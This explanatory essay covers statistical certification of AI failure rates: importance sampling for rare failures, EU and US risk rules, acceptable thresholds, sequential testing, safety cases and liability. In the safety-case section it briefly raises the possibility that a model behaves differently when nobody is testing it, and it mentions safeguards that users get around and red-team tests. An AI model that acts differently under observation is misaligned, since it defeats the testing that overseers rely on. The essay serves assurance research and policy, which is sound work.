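DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has worked with researchers at Berkeley on another route to a certificate. The method is to find the conditions in which a machine fails, test those conditions heavily, and correct for the extra testing. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, explains the method for machines that move around, such as drones and autonomous vessels. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematics and two simulated examples.

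In the first example, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car, which brakes. A simplified model gives the starting distances and speeds from which the following car should always be able to stop, assuming it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. When the researchers simulated gentler braking, at 3 metres per second squared, some of the supposedly safe starting conditions led to a collision within ten seconds.

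To find these conditions, they used a surrogate model, a quick statistical approximation that predicts which starting conditions will lead to failure and how uncertain each prediction is. After each simulation, the program updated the surrogate and usually picked the next condition near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe. Occasionally it picked one at random, in case it had missed another dangerous region. The researchers then drew a simple shape around the predicted failures.

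The certification step uses importance sampling on a mixture. A share s of the simulations start inside the dangerous region, and the rest start from conditions drawn as they would occur in normal operation. Because part of the sample always comes from normal operation, no failure can have a weight above

W = 1 / (1 − s)

With s = 15%, no weight can exceed 1.18. Drawing each simulation entirely from one distribution or the other avoids the enormous weights that made an upper bound impractical for Angell and colleagues' steered chatbots.

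With a cap on the weights, the researchers can state a "probably approximately correct" bound, which is another name for an upper confidence bound of the kind used throughout. For N simulations it is

Z + √[2V ln(2/α) / N] + 7W ln(2/α) / [3(N − 1)]

where Z is the weighted estimate of the failure rate and V is the variance of the weighted results. Good targeting reduces V and therefore the middle term. The last term allows for what the sample may have missed, and no amount of good targeting removes it.

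A poor surrogate makes this bound looser but doesn't make it wrong. In the second example, a simulated drone had to stay above 0.92 metres after the first second and below 1.5 metres for the whole five-second flight. The surrogate missed some failures, but the simulations drawn from normal operation could still reveal them. RoMA lacks this protection because an error in the assumed bell curve directly affects the result.

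For the drone, the new method improved modestly on plain testing. With a million simulations and 99.9999% confidence, it gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from the exact method. The true rate, estimated from 100 million plain simulations, was about 1.37%. For the cruise control, where the true rate was 0.845%, the new method's bound approached the true rate much faster. The gap between them shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of simulations, while the gap for the exact method shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

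Neither failure was rare by the standards of certification, since both happened about once in 100 runs. For a δ of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the last term requires more than 12 billion simulations, even if Z and V are both zero. An exact test with no failures needs 4.6 billion, so the method can't certify very low rates with less testing than an exact test. It helps when the true rate is only a little below δ, because a plain test then contains many failures and random variation in their number keeps the exact bound high.

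DNV states that the guarantee holds only if the simulator matches the real machine well enough, the assumed operating conditions are right and the statistical conditions are met. It presents the bound as one piece of evidence in a wider argument for safety. In the drone example, the researchers chose the operating conditions, using a bell curve cut off at fixed limits for each of 12 quantities, such as position and tilt. These conditions did not include a gust of wind or a failing motor.

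The method also requires testers to calculate how probable each sampled condition is under both distributions. They can do this for a drone's starting position, but nobody can calculate the probability of each question that patients will ask. A chatbot's developer could avoid this by drawing the questions from real traffic and applying the mixture only to the answers, whose probabilities the model supplies. If 85% of whole answers came from the original model and 15% from an unsafe version, the weights would again be at most 1.18 and the same formula would give a valid upper bound for that traffic. The developer would still need a reliable way to judge the answers, whereas a driving simulator detects collisions automatically.

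## Who decides what failure rate is acceptable, and who checks it?

Levy and Perl's certificate needs an acceptable failure rate, δ, that a public authority has set in advance. The European Union's AI Act and the main American guidance on AI risk don't provide one. They leave developers to choose the number, and often to run the test as well.

### What the rules require

The AI Act places duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the developer must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk, from each hazard and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgment or what level of risk is acceptable.

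Failure rates are relevant to the paragraph on testing, which requires developers to test a system before release against predefined "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A developer could set δ at one unsafe answer in 1,000 and support it with a test of 2,995 answers, all of them safe. That would help with the testing requirement, but the developer would still have to search for foreseeable risks and reduce each known risk where feasible, even if the overall failure rate were already below δ.

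The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, without giving a figure. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article does not require a confidence bound, so the stated accuracy may be only a point estimate.

These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

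Separate duties for the largest general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act identifies models that may pose "systemic risk" by whether their training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

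The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, developers model how a danger could lead to harm, estimate the risk and compare it with criteria for acceptance. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution or as a label such as "moderate". They must leave a safety margin for improvements in the model's abilities after the test, for tests that failed to bring out what it can do, and for safeguards that users get around. An upper confidence bound accounts only for chance in which questions the testers drew, so it does not cover any of these.

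In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations define their "risk tolerances", but Koessler and colleagues find that the framework offers little guidance on how to do so. None of the provisions described here sets a failure rate or accepts a statistical bound in place of scenario analysis.

### Should regulators set a number?

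Koessler and colleagues compare two kinds of limit. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide someone through making a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, for example by capping how much a model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack. An acceptable failure rate lies between the two. It is closer to harm than a capability is, but converting it into a risk requires knowing how many outputs the system produces and how often a failure hurts someone.

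The researchers favor risk thresholds partly because a company that has already seen its results can usually persuade itself that they are acceptable. Setting the limit first makes this harder. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets regulators treat different dangers consistently. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. The researchers therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. Companies would rely mainly on capability thresholds, which they would set partly by using risk thresholds. Exceeding a risk threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

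Regulators outside AI have mostly copied their limits from other industries, and the limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Many regulators set the limit for the death of a given individual at one in a million per year.

Applying that second figure to a chatbot would mean allowing each user a yearly risk of death of one in a million. Medical Economics reported that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day, so the limit would allow 40 deaths a year among them. At 125 million health messages a day, that is slightly less than one fatal answer per billion. By the rule of three, it would take about 3.4 billion answers without a death to support that rate. The limit would therefore be too strict to test, and many people would still consider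 it too lenient.

Another choice is whether to limit the total risk or only the increase over a baseline. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase where a danger such as cybercrime already exists. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models, so total risk can rise gradually without anyone noticing. If a rule allowed each model to fail 10% more often than the one before, the failure rate could be 2.6 times as high after ten releases. A fixed δ for the whole system would prevent this.

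### Evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened

Testers can't measure the rate of pandemics caused with a chatbot's help if none have happened. For such harms, Koessler and colleagues would accept estimates from models of how the harm could come about, supported by expert judgement and data on near misses and smaller incidents. They suggest having different assessors estimate the probability of each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the pathogen. This makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but a bias the assessors share still compounds across the steps. If five assessors each give half the true probability for their step, the estimate for the whole attack is 1/32 of the true value.

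Testing can put a bound on one of the probabilities in a risk estimate. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a capable group attempts an attack in a given year, and that a chatbot's help would turn failure into success in between 1% and 10% of attempts. Five independent red-team campaigns without a success support an upper bound of 45% on the chance that the group gets this help. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a yearly risk of between 0.045% and 0.45%. With about 300 such campaigns, the bound would fall to 1% and the risk to between 0.001% and 0.01%. The additional testing would cut the estimate by a factor of 45 but would not narrow the experts' tenfold range. The calculation also assumes that the attackers are no more capable than the red team.

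Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who consider extinction-level disasters from frontier AI very likely, demand more in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The essay is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series in which writers give their own views. They reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated December 2023 to March 2025. None of the frameworks stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating it.

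They object in particular to managing dangers one at a time. Anthropic, for example, had promised to make a compelling case that none of the threats it left unevaluated carried substantial risk, but this doesn't limit the combined risk from those threats. If there were 100 of them, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10%.

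Collman and colleagues want companies to publish the total risk they expect to cause, how much each safeguard reduces it, how often their tests miss a dangerous capability, and how much risk they would accept. They would count even "a 5% chance of catastrophe through pathways we have not anticipated" as an answer if the company explained where the 5% came from. If the total is too high, they want the company to stop or explain publicly why it is continuing.

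Some of these numbers are much easier to check than others. Developers can use positive controls to measure how often a test misses a known problem. In AuditBench, for example, the best tool failed in 42% of runs. But a company that claims a 5% chance of unforeseen catastrophe and one that claims 0.05% will most likely have the same record of no catastrophes. Collman and colleagues reply that publishing a guess at least gives others something to criticise. That is a good reason to publish it, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

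MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, describes a case in which experts had good evidence about an unprecedented disaster. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. One of them, Arthur Compton, decided to leave the project if the chance was above three in a million. The physicists had no trials to count, but they understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate the risk. Nobody can yet make such a calculation for a large neural network.

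Ziosi and colleagues don't say what evidence would be enough. They say it is still unsettled how to model risks with little historical data, when to rely on expert opinion and how to combine very different harms into one judgement. It is also unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. They warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

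### Choosing the questions and the judge

Even for failures that testers can count, a developer who controls the test can get a good result without misreporting anything. Suppose a medical chatbot gives unsafe answers to 2% of questions about doses and to no others. If half of patients' questions concern doses, the failure rate in use is 1%, and a test of 520 real patient questions has a 0.5% chance of producing no unsafe answers. If the developer instead writes 520 questions of which only one in 20 concerns a dose, the failure rate on the test is 0.1%, and the chance of no unsafe answers rises to 59%.

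The choice of judge matters just as much. In Gao's comparison, the best automated judge caught 97.4% of harmful answers and the worst caught 5.9%. If the failure rate were 1%, the best judge would miss every harmful answer in a test of 520 answers 0.6% of the time, and the worst would do so 74% of the time.

The developer should register the test in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. The registration would record the source of the prompts, the definition of a failure, the judge and its measured error rates, the number of trials and the rule for stopping. Someone else should then draw the prompts, so that the developer can't train the system on them. An independent body would also have to approve the plan, because the developer could still register a source of prompts that makes the system look safer than it is.

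Independent assessment is hard to arrange. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits of AI systems that found many "external" assessments were partly internal, because the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block the publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include shared or public funding, having the regulator assign auditors in rotation from a list, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

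Independent testers need access to the model's internals for most methods of measuring rare failures. Developers worry that such access could leak trade secrets or enable misuse. Few outside organisations have the expertise and computing power to use that access, so a small group of assessors could end up checking the whole industry.

### Testing until the system passes

A system whose failure rate is exactly δ has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If the developer can try again after each failure, the chance of at least one pass in 14 independent attempts is

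1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup> = 51%

If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing each independent test, its chance of passing at least once in 45 attempts is about 90%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because developers normally make a small change and test again.

A regulator could require developers to register every attempt and share a total allowance of 5% among them. The first attempt might get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, halving each time. However many attempts the developer makes, the chance that any version with a failure rate above δ passes stays below 5%. For a δ of one in 1,000, each new attempt requires about 690 more clean prompts than the last:

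| Attempt | Allowed chance of wrongly passing | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3,688 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 4,380 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 5,073 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 9,923 |

It is also fair to want a second chance, because an ordinary zero-failure test would often reject a good system. A system that fails only once in 10,000 prompts has a 26% chance of failing at least once in a test of 2,995 prompts.

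A sequential test deals with this by letting testers continue after a failure. They keep a running score, which starts at 1. After each prompt, they multiply the score by the probability of the result if the failure rate were acceptable, here one in 10,000, divided by its probability if the failure rate were at the limit of one in 1,000. A clean answer multiplies the score by 0.9999 / 0.999, or about 1.0009. A failure multiplies it by 0.1. The system passes when the score reaches 20.

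If a system's failure rate is exactly at the limit, its expected score is 1 at every stage of the test. By Ville's inequality, the score has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance is no higher for worse systems. Testers can therefore check the score after every prompt and continue as long as they like.

A system with no failures passes after 3,327 prompts, and each failure adds about 2,560 more. The good system will pass eventually, after about 4,500 prompts on average. But after a repair, the test has to start again with a smaller share of the allowance.

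### Who bears the failures, and how serious are they?

A low average can hide a group that bears most of the failures. Suppose 1% of health questions concern infants, and a chatbot answers 5% of these unsafely but 0.01% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.06%, which is within a δ of 0.1%, but questions about infants account for 83% of the unsafe answers.

Testers can prevent this by calculating a bound for each group and certifying the system only if every group passes. With ten groups and a δ of one in 1,000, they would need 2,995 prompts without a failure in each group, or about 30,000 in all. As with PROSAC's attack settings, they don't need a stricter confidence level, because the system has to pass every test.

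Requiring zero failures can reject good systems. A system that fails once in 10,000 prompts in every group has only a 5% chance of getting through all 30,000 without a failure. Sequential tests would eventually pass it, after about 45,000 prompts on average. Somebody also has to decide which groups to test, and the tests won't protect a group that nobody thought of.

The limit could be stricter for some groups than for others. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American oil and gas facilities, which must meet tighter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. The AI Act requires developers to consider whether a high-risk system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, but doesn't require a separate failure rate for them.

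To keep a single rate from treating trivial and fatal errors alike, a regulator can set a δ for each class of severity, and testers can use the same sample to check all of them. For a medical chatbot, the limits and the clean answers needed for 95% confidence might be:

| Worst outcome of the answer | Acceptable failure rate | Clean answers needed | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
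| Minor harm | 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| Serious injury | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |
| Death | 1 in a million | 3 million | 100,000 hours |

The limit on fatal advice is the most important and by far the hardest to test, and physicians could hardly read enough answers to check it. An automated judge could read them all, but it would have to be very good at recognising fatal advice.

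If each kind of failure has its own limit, the total failure rate also needs one. With ten kinds of failure, each limited to one in 1,000, a system could fail once in 100 answers and still meet every limit. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar problem in the American regulation of rocket launches. Regulators had allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

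### How a bound fits into a safety case

When testing can't establish how often a failure will occur, a regulator needs an argument as well as test results. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ziosi and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases for some risks. Some researchers want to go further and use them to argue that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a set limit for as long as the system is in use.

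A bound supports one claim in the argument that a chatbot is safe to release, for example that it gives an unsafe answer to at most one in 10,000 of the test questions. The argument also requires that real questions resemble the test questions, that the judge's errors are small enough, that the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it, that safeguards stop attackers, and that monitoring will catch later changes.

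Doubts about these claims add up. If assessors are 95% confident in each of the six, their confidence that all six are true could be as low as 70%. It would be 74% if the doubts were independent, and could be higher if they shared a cause, such as a poor choice of test questions that might undermine several claims at once.

Let a be the probability that the argument is sound and b the bound on the failure rate if it is. If the argument is unsound, the system might in the worst case fail every time. The probability that the next answer is unsafe is then at most

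a × b + (1 − a)

If we are 99% confident in the argument behind a bound of one in 10,000, and assume failure is certain if the argument is wrong, the overall probability of failure is at most 1.01%. Improving the bound to one in a billion would only lower this to 1%, because nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument. By this measure, spending money on more test prompts would be a waste.

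Assessors can improve the result by showing that the system would still be tolerable if the main argument were wrong. If a separate safeguard keeps the failure rate below one in 100 in that case, the probability that the next answer is a failure drops to about one in 5,000. A modest bound that holds without the main argument is therefore worth more here than a very low bound that depends on it.

The 99% is the weak point, because assessors usually have to rely on judgement for such figures. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for building safety cases for frontier AI are at an early stage, with little guidance on how to include test results. They also question whether safety cases suit the technology at all. Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems with well-understood dangers, and a persuasive document about a poorly understood system may create a false sense of safety.

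### Who accepts the remaining failures?

Any δ above zero means a system that meets the standard may still harm somebody. MIRI notes that NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission. The astronauts know spaceflight is dangerous and choose to go. A patient who asks a chatbot about a dose has probably never seen the chatbot's failure rate. Victims of a cyberattack planned with a model's help may never have used the model, and so had no opportunity to consent to the risk.

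Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds. They point out that companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they release a model, so declining to set a number doesn't avoid the choice. Public consultation can help, and the US nuclear regulator has used it. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels that would include affected members of the public. Neither approach includes people in other countries, although a model can harm them too.

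People also disagree about whether a certificate should protect a developer from being sued. Without protection, an honest bound could become evidence against the developer, since it amounts to a written statement that some failures may occur. Developers might respond by testing or publishing less. A developer who kept to a limit the government set can also fairly argue that the government accepted those failures.

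A certificate covers only a failure rate, but a court has to consider a particular injury. Suppose a chatbot has a certified rate of one unsafe answer in 10,000, and the developer learns that a tenth of its failures come from one fault that an engineer could fix in an afternoon. If the certificate gave full legal protection, the developer could leave the fault in place. Many safety regulators would not accept that, because they require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing them until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues for interpreting the Act's phrase about acceptable remaining risk in light of this principle.

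A court could treat the certificate as evidence of reasonable care rather than as a complete defence. An injured person could rebut it by showing that the developer knew about the fault, had changed the system since the test or had withheld bad results. Compensation could also be separate from blame, as in countries that pay people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of negligence. If developers funded such a scheme in proportion to the injuries their systems caused, they would have a reason to keep reducing the failure rate even after it fell below δ.
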